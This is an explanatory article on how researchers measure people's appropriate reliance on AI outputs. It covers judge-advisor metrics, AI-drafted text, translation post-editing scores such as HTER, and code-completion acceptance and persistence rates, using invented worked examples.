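# Appropriate reliance on AI outputs that are not simply right or wrong

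## Reliance on answers that are right or wrong, and on drafts that are neither

Appropriate reliance on AI is a concept from human–computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. People rely appropriately when they use an AI system's output where it is good and set it aside where it is bad. Overreliance means using output that one should have rejected or repaired, and underreliance means rejecting or redoing output that one should have used. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) connects these terms to a 1997 typology of how people misuse and disuse automation. One of its examples of overreliance is a court brief in which lawyers cited six cases invented by a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Someone underrelies if they see a machine make one mistake and ignore its sound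 recommendations from then on.

Most researchers work with a stricter definition, in which "good" means "correct". In *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly. They include acting because a person can spot an error and still not dare to contradict the AI. Their definition suits an AI-drafted email much less well than it suits a system that outputs one label, such as "this hotel review is fake" or "this patient has the disease".

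### Trust and reliance

Reliance is a behavior, so an observer can record it. Trust is an attitude, an expectation that the system will help when things could go wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates the two with the example of a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser and still decide that following the advice is best, or trust the adviser in general and turn down one recommendation. People also rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time.

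Experimenters cannot measure reliance with a trust questionnaire alone. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust and belief followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the correlation was only .425. Their scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

### The judge-advisor experiment

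The usual way to observe reliance comes from psychology research on how people take advice from other people. In a judge-advisor experiment, the participant, called the "judge", answers a question alone, sees an advisor's answer, then answers again. The first answer shows what the person would have done without help. In AI research, the advisor is a model. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this kind of sequence.

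Each trial then goes into a table with four cells. This version follows *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a lecture by Liao, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan.

| | The person uses the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Good output | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Bad output | Overreliance | Appropriate non-reliance |

To fill in the table, an experimenter needs ground truth, an independently established correct answer to score the output against. The person must also either accept the output as it is or reject it. Liao identifies both conditions as assumptions that researchers carried over from decision-support systems. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, adds a third assumption, made in most studies, that an output is either fully right or fully wrong.

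### Five ways to put a number on it

The two simplest measures do not require ground truth at all. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju give them in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's answer ÷ all answers

switch fraction = answers the person changed to match the AI ÷ answers on which the person and the AI first disagreed

The agreement fraction counts both people who followed the AI and people who already agreed with it. The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI.

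When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far a person moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam is 400 km, hears 500 km as advice, and settles on 450 km. The weight of advice is the 50 km shift divided by the 100 km gap, or 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and a person who adopts it completely scores 1. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, the typical mean in such experiments is about 0.3, so people usually favour their own judgment. But the mean can mislead, because a group in which seven people ignore the advice and three adopt it completely also averages 0.3, even though none of them combined the advice with their own estimate.

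None of these three measures depends on whether the advice was correct. Schemmer and colleagues wanted a measure that does, and proposed two rates, both restricted to trials where either the person's first answer or the advice was right and the other was wrong:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that the person corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by correct advice

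relative self-reliance = right first answers that the person kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person with perfect judgment would score 1 on each. They exclude trials in which the AI confirms the person's first answer, because if the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves.

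To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose Ana and Ben both judge whether the same 20 hotel reviews are genuine or fake, give the same first answers, and see the same AI advice.

| First answer | AI advice | Reviews | Ana's final answer is right | Ben's final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 3 | 1 |
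| Right | Wrong | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Ana and Ben each switched to the AI's answer four times. Ana was right to switch three of those times, and Ben only once. They have the same switch fraction (4 ÷ 10, or 40%) and the same final agreement with the AI (14 of 20 reviews, or 70%). Ana's relative AI reliance is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%, and her relative self-reliance is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Ben's figures are 1 ÷ 6 (17%) and 1 ÷ 4 (25%). Both started with 12 correct answers, but Ana finished with 14 and Ben with 10.

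The same table shows that the four cells are too coarse even when ground truth exists. Ana's final answer matched wrong advice on three reviews, so the plain count gives her three cases of overreliance, but on two of them she had chosen the wrong answer before she saw the advice. Ma and colleagues raise this objection in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024). Definitions also differ between publications. Passi and colleagues use Schemmer's term "correct AI reliance" but measure it as agreement with all correct outputs, including those that only confirm a correct first answer. Ana would score 11 ÷ 14, or 79%, on their version and 50% on the original.

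Schemmer and colleagues measured their two rates in an experiment in which 200 participants each judged 16 hotel reviews. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%, so people mostly stuck to their first answer whether or not they should have. With highlighting, relative AI reliance rose to about 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance barely changed. Average trust was nearly identical in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), which is another reason to distinguish trust from reliance.

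The experimenters chose reviews so that the model was right on exactly half of them, because they needed enough wrong advice to study. The model was right on 86% of reviews overall, so the rates measured in the experiment are a poor guide to how people would behave with it in ordinary use. Each participant also contributed only a handful of trials to each rate.

Researchers still use these measures. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs at once, reports agreement fraction, switch fraction and both of Schemmer's rates. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used relative AI reliance and eight used the agreement fraction. All 22 asked participants to choose among fixed options, and one also asked for a numerical value. This is partly because the reviewers included only experiments with objective measures of over- or underreliance. Even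 so, they describe metrics for generative AI, whose outputs often have no fixed ground truth, as "highly underexplored".

### One AI-drafted email

In another invented case, a project manager has to tell a client that a delivery will be two weeks late, and she asks a chatbot for a draft. It produces six sentences: an apology, the reason for the delay, the new delivery date, an offer of a 10% discount, a proposal for a phone call, and thanks for the client's patience. The date is wrong by a week and nobody at the firm has authorised a discount, but the other four sentences are fine. She corrects the date, deletes the discount offer and sends the rest.

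The draft is partly correct, and the four-cell table has no row for that. If an experimenter scores the email as a whole, the wrong date makes it a bad output, and the manager's use of it counts as overreliance. If the experimenter scores it sentence by sentence, she relied on it appropriately throughout, because she used the four good sentences and did not use the two bad ones as written. Her behavior is the same in both cases, but the experimenter has changed what Ibrahim and colleagues call the "unit of reliance". With text, that unit can be a word, a sentence or a whole topic, and nothing in the email determines which is right. They also note that a person may accept the general direction of a text while doubting a particular claim in it.

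Her use of the draft is also a matter of degree. Liao lists a range of actions between completely adopting an LLM's output and completely rejecting it. A person may adopt some of it and then edit, adopt selectively, or take only inspiration from its themes or from a single sub-point. Someone who dislikes the draft and writes her own email but borrows the idea of a phone call has relied on the AI a little, though an accept-or-reject record would show a rejection.

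Researchers can measure reliance as a share of the text instead of a yes or no. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports an adoption score from 0 to 1, the fraction of a final text that the researchers can trace to AI text. They compute it once from near-verbatim overlap in runs of words and once from similarity of meaning, so that paraphrases count too. The score is better than a yes or no for measuring how much AI text a person used, but it shows very little about whether the use was appropriate. A manager who sends the draft untouched, with the wrong date and the discount still in it, scores close to 1. One who deletes the discount but misses the date scores almost the same as one who deletes the discount and fixes the date, because fixing the date changes only one number in the text.

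The judge-advisor design is also hard to use here, for the more basic reason that the manager never wrote a first version. She asked for a draft so that she would not have to. An experimenter could make her write one before showing her the AI's, but that would remove most of the reason for asking for help, and the two drafts would still be hard to compare. The weight of advice works for numbers because 450 lies halfway between 400 and 500, but there is no similar scale for measuring where a final email falls between two drafts.

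A three-line email with the date and an apology might have worked as well as a warm one that explained everything. When Ana and the AI disagreed about a hotel review, exactly one of them was wrong. But when the manager's version of the email differs from the chatbot's, both may be good or both bad, and switching from one to the other is neither a correction nor a mistake. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) makes a similar point about essays, where students rely on a text they produced with the AI and its quality can be judged in more than one way.

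Liao adds that "good" depends on whom one asks. In her example, a job seeker writes a cover letter with an LLM. The applicant wants it to be persuasive and coherent, the employer cares about facts and transparency, and rival applicants care about fairness. Liao argues that there may be no single correct way to settle such a conflict, since it comes from a difference in values. The late-delivery email involves a similar conflict, since the client might be delighted with the discount.

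Finally, nobody may know the right answer. The manager can look up the delivery date in the schedule, but she can't look up whether she should have given the real reason for the delay. She may learn in a month that the client stayed, but neither she nor an experimenter can learn what the client would have done after a different email. This difficulty is separate from having many good versions. A panel of experienced managers might agree that five versions are good and two are bad, and an experimenter could score against their verdict, but even the panel would be guessing how the client would have responded to a different email. The problem is greater when people ask about their own lives. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer.

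### Why the older measures fail for conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues give a general explanation of why agreement and switch fraction fit LLMs poorly, beginning with the fact that people use LLMs interactively. The judge-advisor design requires a clear separation between what the person thought and what the machine contributed. In a conversation, the manager might ask for a shorter draft, paste in a paragraph of her own, ask for a friendlier tone and then rewrite the ending, which leaves no single moment of decision to record. The words she kept may not show how the chatbot influenced her. If its draft opened with an apology, she may never have considered opening with the new date.

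Ibrahim and colleagues' second reason is the complexity of text. Agreement and switch fraction assume that an answer is either right or wrong, and they show that this assumption fails even for a choice between option A and option B. An older model would recommend one of the two. An LLM may argue for both, decline to choose, or recommend A with several arguments of varying strength. If the user finds the arguments for A convincing but still picks B, the switch fraction counts no reliance, although the arguments may have changed how the user thinks about the problem.

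Fluency also makes text harder to judge. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) contrasts the bounded predictions of many earlier decision aids with the open-ended claims, summaries and analyses of generative systems, which read like testimony and can lead people to defer to them even when they are wrong. Passi and colleagues add that long outputs take effort to check, and that users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy instead of checking.

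Finally, someone may use the same chatbot to look up a fact, fix a program and decide whether to leave a partner, and success means something different each time. Ibrahim and colleagues think weight of advice is the only established measure that extends beyond discrete answers, and their example is still numerical estimation. The measure works without ground truth if the answers fall on a scale. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, participants rated how trustworthy faces looked on a scale from 0 to 100, saw the average rating of 199 earlier participants as advice, and then revised their own ratings. The researchers could measure how far people moved on a question with no correct answer, but they could not tell from that whether anyone should have moved.

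Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance on open-ended tasks by its outcomes instead of by the output. They accept that ground truth still works for tasks such as looking up facts, but open-ended texts are also full of small facts. The delivery date in the manager's email, for example, has a right answer, so an experimenter could run an ordinary judge-advisor trial on it and calculate both of Schemmer's rates, though the trial would cover only one of the email's six sentences.

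## Machine translation: measuring how much of a draft is corrected

Professional translators have worked for decades with drafts like the project manager's, in which some sentences are fine and others are wrong. They compare a machine translation with the source text and repair it. This work is called post-editing, which O'Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, defines as identifying and correcting the errors in a machine translation. As a test of reliance, it lies somewhere between the hotel reviews and the email. A sentence usually has many good translations, so there is no single correct answer, but translators can still check the source text to see whether a translation has the wrong number or has dropped a "not".

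### Time, keystrokes and thought

The translation researcher Hans Krings ran early experiments on post-editing in 1989 and 1990. *Repairing Texts* (Krings and Koby) describes how he had groups of translators correct machine output with and without the source text. He distinguished three kinds of effort. Temporal effort is the time the work takes. Technical effort is the physical work of making the changes, such as typing and deleting. Cognitive effort is the thinking it takes to find an error and plan a correction.

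These don't always rise and fall together. Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, explain that some errors are easy to spot but take a lot of editing, while others take a few keystrokes but a lot of thought. The wrong delivery date in the manager's email is the second kind, because it is quick to correct but easy to miss.

Krings's timings depended heavily on the working conditions. *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (Green, Heer and Manning, 2013) reports that his translators took 7% less time to post-edit than to translate unaided when they worked on paper, but 20% more on a computer screen. He also asked them to think aloud, which slowed them down by nearly a third.

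Later researchers switched to software that logs keystrokes. These logs measure time and technical effort directly, but researchers have to infer cognitive effort, usually from pauses or eye movements. Koponen and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about how long a pause must be to count (one second and five seconds are both common), and that a translator who stops typing may be planning a correction, checking the last one, or doing something else. *Time Is Effort* (2025) proposes using post-editing time to evaluate grammar-correction tools as well, by measuring how long people need to fix their output.

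### Edit rate

A cheaper method ignores the process and compares the draft with the final text. The standard measure comes from Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*:

translation edit rate (TER) = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) ÷ number of words in the reference translation

A program searches for the smallest number of edits that turns the machine's version into the reference, a translation written by a person. Each edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one word, or shifts a run of words to another place. A shift counts as one edit regardless of the run's length or how far it moves. If there are several references, the program counts the edits to the closest one and divides by the average length of the references.

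Snover and colleagues give this example:

- Reference: Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times
- Machine: This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times

To turn the machine's sentence into the reference, the program moves "this week" (one shift), replaces "the Saudis" with "Saudi Arabia" (two substitutions) and adds "American" (one insertion). The reference has 13 words, so these 4 edits give a TER of 4 ÷ 13, or 31%.

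This is a harsh score for a fluent sentence that lacks only the word "American". The other three edits only bring it closer to one person's choice of words. Snover and colleagues therefore defined a human-targeted version, HTER, in which a person edits the machine's sentence until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the edited sentence becomes the reference. Here an editor could add just "American", for an HTER of 1 ÷ 13, or 8%. In their experiment on 100 sentences translated from Arabic by two systems, the average edit rate was 49.6% against four ready-made references and 33.5% against the edited sentences.

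Publications differ on which length to divide the number of edits by when calculating HTER. Snover and colleagues kept the length of the original references, so that an editor could not lower the score by writing a longer sentence. *Post-editing quality* (Koponen and Salmi, 2017) describes HTER as the number of edits divided by the length of the post-edited text.

Snover and colleagues designed HTER to grade translation systems. They coached editors to make as few changes as possible, then had other people check every edited sentence without seeing the machine's version. This check raised the average HTER because the first editors had overlooked small errors such as wrong verb agreement. Ordinary post-editing usually has neither safeguard, so an HTER score calculated from it also depends on how carefully the translator read.

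### Editors with the same score

Suppose three translators each correct a different 40-word draft, and each correction replaces one word.

| Editor | Errors in the draft | Errors fixed | Correct words changed | HTER | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| David | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Eva | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 |

Carla, David and Eva each made 4 edits in 40 words. Carla corrected all four errors in her draft and changed nothing else. David also corrected four errors, but his draft had twelve, so eight remained. Eva missed all four errors in hers and replaced four good words with synonyms she preferred. Edit distance reflects both the quality of the draft and the care of the reader. Giving everyone the same draft removes the difference in draft quality between Carla and David, but Carla and Eva still get the same score.

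Better drafts don't solve the problem, because a translator who checks every word of an error-free draft and one who never reads it both score 0.

HTER scores are hard to interpret. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators had an average HTER of 8.0%, while experts in natural language processing, the field that builds translation systems, scored more than 10 points higher. The researchers take the low scores as a sign that the machine's output was good. They attribute the gap to different ideas of post-editing, since translators tend to follow established guidelines. Both explanations are plausible, but HTER alone can't rule out that the translators scored low because they missed errors.

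### Under-editing, over-editing and taste

A translator under-edits by leaving an error that needed fixing, and over-edits by changing something that was already good enough. At the scale of a word or phrase, under-editing is overreliance and over-editing is underreliance. Much over-editing consists of preferential changes, where the translator replaces accurate, grammatical wording with wording they prefer.

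Translators often make changes that are only a matter of preference, and they often miss essential ones. In a 2013 study by de Almeida, reported by Koponen and colleagues, preferential changes made up 16% to 25% of all changes. Translators failed to make an essential change in 11% to 15% of cases and introduced new errors in about 5%. These figures vary with the language pair.

Getting such figures requires someone to judge the edits one by one. Koponen and Salmi did this for five translation students who corrected a Finnish machine translation of a 385-word text from the BBC's website. The researchers assessed whether each edit was correct and whether it was necessary, and judged 34% of the edits unnecessary (a later summary of the same pilot gives 38%). About a third of the edits counted in these students' HTER therefore did not correspond to any machine error.

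Whether an edit is necessary depends on what the translation is for. The students' instructions for light post-editing were to use as much of the machine's text as possible, get the meaning and grammar right, and change sentence structure only where the meaning was wrong or unclear. Full post-editing aims for a text as good as a human translation, including in style. The machine had translated "output" as *tuotanto* ("production") in one sentence and *julkaisu* ("publication") in another. Where both words were acceptable, Koponen and Salmi counted changing one for consistency as unnecessary, because the task was light post-editing. A publisher who wanted consistent terminology would count the same change as necessary.

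At the other extreme, O'Brien notes that errors may not need fixing if the reader only wants the gist. A translator who leaves a clumsy or even wrong phrase in such a text may be relying on the machine sensibly. HTER is calculated the same way whatever the text is for, so no edit rate is right in general.

Guidelines don't remove all doubt either. Koponen and Salmi describe a 2014 study in which three trainee translators understood the rules on grammar and meaning but interpreted the rules on style differently. The trainees later reported spending a lot of time on unnecessary stylistic changes.

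### Independent error annotation

Researchers can separate the quality of the draft from the care of the editor by having other people mark the errors in both the draft and the final text. In a widely used scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks the words that contain an error, assigns the error a category such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or wrong register, and rates its severity. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with a "neutral" level for acceptable wording that the annotator would have translated differently, so that annotators' tastes do not count as errors.

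The three invented editors no longer look alike when errors are counted this way. Carla's text goes from 4 errors to 0, David's from 12 to 8, and Eva's stays at 4. The counts do not show how much of Eva's work was unnecessary, since replacing one good word with another leaves the total unchanged. Measuring that still requires the edit rate, or judgments of individual edits like those of Koponen and Salmi.

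### Post-editing compared with translating from nothing

By 2013, companies had published several trials of post-editing, with mixed results. Green and colleagues cite one at the software company Autodesk, in which post-editing cut translation time by 74% on average and lowered the error rate. They also cite one at the company Tilde, in which post-editing saved time but every translator made more errors. Few trials reported whether their differences were statistically significant.

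For a controlled experiment, Green and colleagues hired 16 professional translators for each of three languages (Arabic, French and German) and gave them 27 English sentences from Wikipedia. Each translator translated some sentences from scratch and others starting from a Google Translate suggestion, which they could edit or delete. The experimenters assigned sentences to the two conditions at random. Crowd workers then compared translations of the same sentence in pairs and chose the better one.

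Post-editing took less time and produced better-ranked translations in all three languages, although the gain in quality was weakest for German. Individual results varied widely, and six of the 16 German translators were faster without the suggestion. Post-editors paused less often, but for longer, and pauses took up more of their working time. The 2012 version of Google Translate was much weaker than its successors, so the experiment is more useful today for its design than as an estimate of time saved.

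It also measured whether the machine's draft influences the final text. For each sentence, Green and colleagues calculated the edit distance between Google's suggestion and every finished translation, including those by people who had never seen it. The post-edited translations were significantly closer to the suggestion than the unaided ones in all three languages.

The unaided translations are important to that comparison because two people who translate the same sentence independently will use many of the same words, and so will a person and a machine. Some of the overlap between a draft and a final text would exist without the draft, so an overlap score on its own exaggerates the draft's influence. The unaided translations also partly make up for the first version that the project manager never wrote. They show what translators would have produced on average without help, though not what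 any particular post-editor would have written.

The draft's influence on the translators did no visible harm here, since the raters preferred the post-edited translations. A draft can shift a writer's opinions and style more in open-ended writing, where no source text determines what the writer has to say.

### Highlighting likely errors

If translators miss errors because they trust fluent text too easily, software might help by marking the suspicious words. Sarti and colleagues tested this with 42 professional translators, 24 of whom did the main editing, from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were social media posts and biomedical abstracts. Translators into the same language all started from the same machine drafts, and the researchers split them into four groups of three:

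- One group saw no highlights.
- One saw highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed when they edited the same draft. This was the best case, since no software could have known it.
- One saw highlights from a model trained on human annotations of translation errors.
- One saw highlights where the translation model itself had been uncertain.

Six more translators for each language then annotated a random subset of 148 segments, mostly single sentences, using the MQM scheme. The drafts of these segments contained 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch. The table shows the share of text each group edited and the average number of major errors its members left.

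| Highlights | Italian: text edited | Italian: major errors left | Dutch: text edited | Dutch: major errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19 | 14% | 24 |
| Other professionals' edits | 12% | 6 | 10% | 32 |
| Trained error detector | 16% | 28 | 9% | 30 |
| Model's own uncertainty | 13% | 42 | 11% | 18 |

Translators who edited more did not reliably leave fewer errors. The Italian translators without highlights changed 5% of the text and left 19 major errors, while those who saw the model's uncertainty highlighted changed 13% and left 42. Judged by edit rate alone, the second group would seem more than twice as thorough. All the Italian groups worked from the same drafts, so the drafts can't explain the difference, but the individual translators may, since each figure comes from only three people. The edit rates also cover the whole task, while the error counts cover only the annotated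 subset.

Italian translators who saw highlights edited more than twice as much as those who didn't, while Dutch translators who saw them edited about a third less. Sarti and colleagues tested whether the highlights had marked real problems or had merely prompted changes by checking how often translators who saw no highlights had edited the same words. Italian translators who saw the trained detector's highlights changed 28% of the highlighted text. Those who saw none changed 14% of the same text, but they were still 3.5 times as likely to edit those words as the rest. The highlights seem to have marked real problems and also to have encouraged extra editing.

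The researchers also planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, such as swapped numbers, corrupted acronyms and reversed statements. These errors, at least, had ground truth, so correcting them was not a matter of taste. Translators without highlights fixed 44% of them, and the three groups with highlights fixed between 60% and 63%.

Marking an error was often not enough to get it fixed. The highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, but translators still left 40% of those errors in place. One planted error changed "no significant differences" in a medical abstract to "significant differences". Half of the translators without highlights corrected it, compared with only a third of those who saw the uncertainty highlights. Those highlights covered 16% to 20% of the text, and translators left at least three quarters of the highlighted text unchanged.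 Some translators said that the highlights often did not mark actual mistakes, or that they had stopped paying attention to the highlights and checked each sentence instead.

No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. In a questionnaire afterwards, most said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. However, the groups with highlights had fixed more of the planted errors.

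## Code completion: accepted suggestions and what happens to them

Programmers also work with machine drafts, usually in smaller pieces than translators do. As they type, a code completion tool such as GitHub Copilot suggests the next few words or lines in grey text after the cursor. The programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to dismiss it. Code is easier to check than a translation in one respect, because a programmer can run it to see whether it works. But many programs can do the same job, so there is still no single correct answer.

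### One suggestion, from display to survival

Suppose Fiona is writing a function that lists a shop's overdue orders. She types the function's name and pauses, and the tool suggests this line:

`return [order for order in orders if order.due_date <= today]`

The line selects every order due today or earlier. An order due today isn't late yet, so `<=` should be `<`. Fiona presses Tab, notices the mistake when she rereads the line, and deletes one character.

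*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) lists the events that Copilot recorded at each step. The researchers worked at GitHub, which makes Copilot, and had four weeks of data from 2,047 users.

| Step | Name of the event | Average number per user |
|---|---|---|
| The software finds a suitable moment for a suggestion | Opportunity | 13,085 |
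| The suggestion appears | Shown | 1,872 |
| The user presses Tab | Accepted | 504 |
| The text is identical 30 seconds later | Unchanged | 329 |
| The text is identical 10 minutes later | Unchanged | 241 |
| The text differs by less than 33% after 10 minutes | Mostly unchanged | 382 |

Acceptance rate is the share of suggestions shown that the user accepts, here 27% (504 of 1,872). Persistence, a short-term form of survival, is the share of accepted suggestions still in place later. After 10 minutes, 48% of accepted suggestions were unchanged and 76% were mostly unchanged.

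In these records, Fiona's suggestion counts as accepted and mostly unchanged. If she had missed the mistake, it would have counted as accepted and unchanged, the best possible result and the same one a flawless suggestion would get. Persistence, like edit distance in translation, therefore doesn't show whether the draft was good or the reader was careless. Ten minutes is also too short for many bugs to come to light.

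### Acceptance rate and felt productivity

Ziegler and colleagues studied which of these measures best reflected how much Copilot helped people. They emailed 17,420 users of a free preview version a survey asking them to rate 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot," on a five-point scale. They averaged each respondent's ratings into a productivity score and compared it with that person's usage data.

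| Measure | Correlation with felt productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted ÷ shown (acceptance rate) | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes ÷ shown | 0.22 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes ÷ shown | 0.17 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes ÷ accepted | 0.04 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes ÷ accepted | 0.00 |

Acceptance rate predicted people's scores best, although it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in them. The researchers had expected persistence to be a better predictor. Their explanation is that a suggestion can be useful as a template to tinker with, even if little of it remains.

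The choice of denominator also explains part of the result. Someone who accepts two suggestions out of 100 and keeps both has perfect persistence per accepted suggestion but got little help. Dividing by the number of suggestions shown also reflects how many the person accepted, and the correlation then rises almost to that of acceptance rate.

The survey supports a claim about how useful programmers feel Copilot is, but it provides little evidence about whether they were right to accept its suggestions, since nobody checked the code. Both measures also depend on the programmer's opinion of the tool. Someone who thinks too highly of Copilot will probably accept more suggestions and report a larger gain in productivity, which would produce a correlation even if many of the suggestions were bad. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that how productive programmers feel may differ from how productive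 they are.

### Checking that happens after acceptance

Programmers often press Tab to accept a suggestion before they have decided whether the code is good, so a logged acceptance doesn't always reflect a decision that it is. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) gave 21 programmers a task to complete with Copilot. The limit was about 20 minutes, and participants took 12 on average. Immediately afterwards, they watched a recording of their screen and labelled what they had been doing between each logged event and the next, choosing from 12 activities such as writing new code, writing an instruction for Copilot, or verifying a suggestion.

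Participants spent the most time verifying suggestions, 22.4% of the average session. They used another label, "deferring thought for later", 61 times to mark when they accepted a suggestion without fully verifying it but planned to do so afterwards.

Programmers have sensible reasons to accept a suggestion before judging it. Accepted code appears in color, which makes it easier to read than the grey text of a suggestion. Copilot also often suggested one line at a time, and a line can depend on code that doesn't exist yet. In one example, Copilot suggested a line that used a function called `cost` before it had suggested the function itself, so the programmer had to accept the line and see what came next before judging it.

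The time between display and acceptance is a poor measure of scrutiny, because programmers who accept a suggestion quickly may check it afterwards. When participants deferred checking, they spent an average of 3.3 seconds verifying the suggestion by the usual measure, which stops at acceptance. Including their later checks raised the average to 15.2 seconds. Participants sometimes also rechecked suggestions they had verified before accepting, which raised the average for those suggestions from 4.0 to 7.0 seconds.

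Participants edited 53% of the suggestions they had put off checking, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. But they went straight on to verify a deferred suggestion only about half the time, and they may never have returned to some of the others. The figures rely on participants' memory of what they were thinking, and 11 of the 21 had never used Copilot before.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferred checking inflates acceptance rates, and recommend measuring the share of accepted suggestions that are still in the code after, say, 10 minutes. This measure would exclude suggestions that people accept just to read them and then delete. It would still count Fiona's line as a success if she never noticed the mistake.

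### What counts as shown and what counts as accepted

Rejections are ambiguous too, because Copilot logs one when the user types something different, even if the user never read the suggestion. Mozannar's participants accepted only 10.7% of the 234 suggestions Copilot showed them while they were writing instructions for it. They may have just wanted to finish their sentence.

*AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) reports a 22% acceptance rate for CodeCompose, an internal tool at Meta, which owns Facebook. The rate is based on 4.5 million suggestions to 16,000 developers. It counts only suggestions that stayed on the screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that developers had a chance to see and understand them.

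Such a rule can greatly change the acceptance rate. As an invented example, suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, and 400 disappear within 750 milliseconds because the programmer is still typing. If programmers accept 132 of the other 600, the acceptance rate is 22% with the rule and 13% without it. The rule is reasonable, but two companies' rates are not comparable unless both use it. A suggestion may also go unread even if it stays on the screen for 750 milliseconds.

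The definition of "accepted" matters just as much. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) studied a tool for Ansible, a language for automating work such as setting up servers. The user describes a task in words and presses Enter, and the tool suggests about six lines of code. The 3,910 people who used it on more than one day received 62,099 suggestions and accepted 40,938, or 65.9%. The researchers then examined what users did to each accepted suggestion.

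| After acceptance | Suggestions | Share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Less than half edited | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Less than half edited, but a different module named | 306 | 0.7% |
| Half or more edited | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted | 7,436 | 18.2% |

A module is the component that carries out an Ansible task, so naming the wrong one usually makes the rest of the code wrong too. Sahoo and colleagues define a "strong acceptance rate" that counts only suggestions in the first two rows. This excludes about a quarter of the original acceptances and gives a rate of 30,483 ÷ 62,099, or 49.1%.

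Users may have made many of the deletions after checking the code. The researchers suggest that users found the grey text hard to review, so they accepted suggestions in order to read them properly and then removed them. If so, these users relied on the tool appropriately, and the initial acceptance rate overstates how many suggestions they approved of.

The stricter rate also misclassifies some suggestions. Users changed the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions, and in 346 of these they shortened it, for example from `ansible.builtin.debug` to `debug`. Both names refer to the same module, and these users often left the rest of the code almost untouched, but strong acceptance counts this stylistic change as a rejection. It excludes suggestions that users treated as templates and mostly rewrote, a kind of help that Ziegler and colleagues thought acceptance rate captured. It also includes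 faulty code when nobody noticed the fault.

Neither rate shows that Lightspeed is better than Copilot, whose rate is 27%. Lightspeed users ask for each suggestion, while Copilot makes suggestions automatically, and Sahoo and colleagues excluded everyone who tried Lightspeed for only one day.

### Raising the rate without improving the suggestions

A company can raise its acceptance rate without improving its model. Ziegler and colleagues warn that cutting each suggestion in half and offering the parts one after the other would probably raise the rate. The invented tool below makes 60-character suggestions, and its users accept 27 out of 100.

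| Version of the tool | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Characters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 27 | 27% | 1,620 |
| Cuts every suggestion in half | 127 | 54 | 43% | 1,620 |
| Hides the 50 least promising suggestions | 50 | 22 | 44% | 1,320 |

In the second version, users who reject the first half of a suggestion never see the other half, so there are still 73 rejections, while 27 acceptances become 54. The same code ends up in the program. In the third version, users lose five suggestions that they would have accepted. They might still prefer this version because it interrupts them half as often, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that they do.

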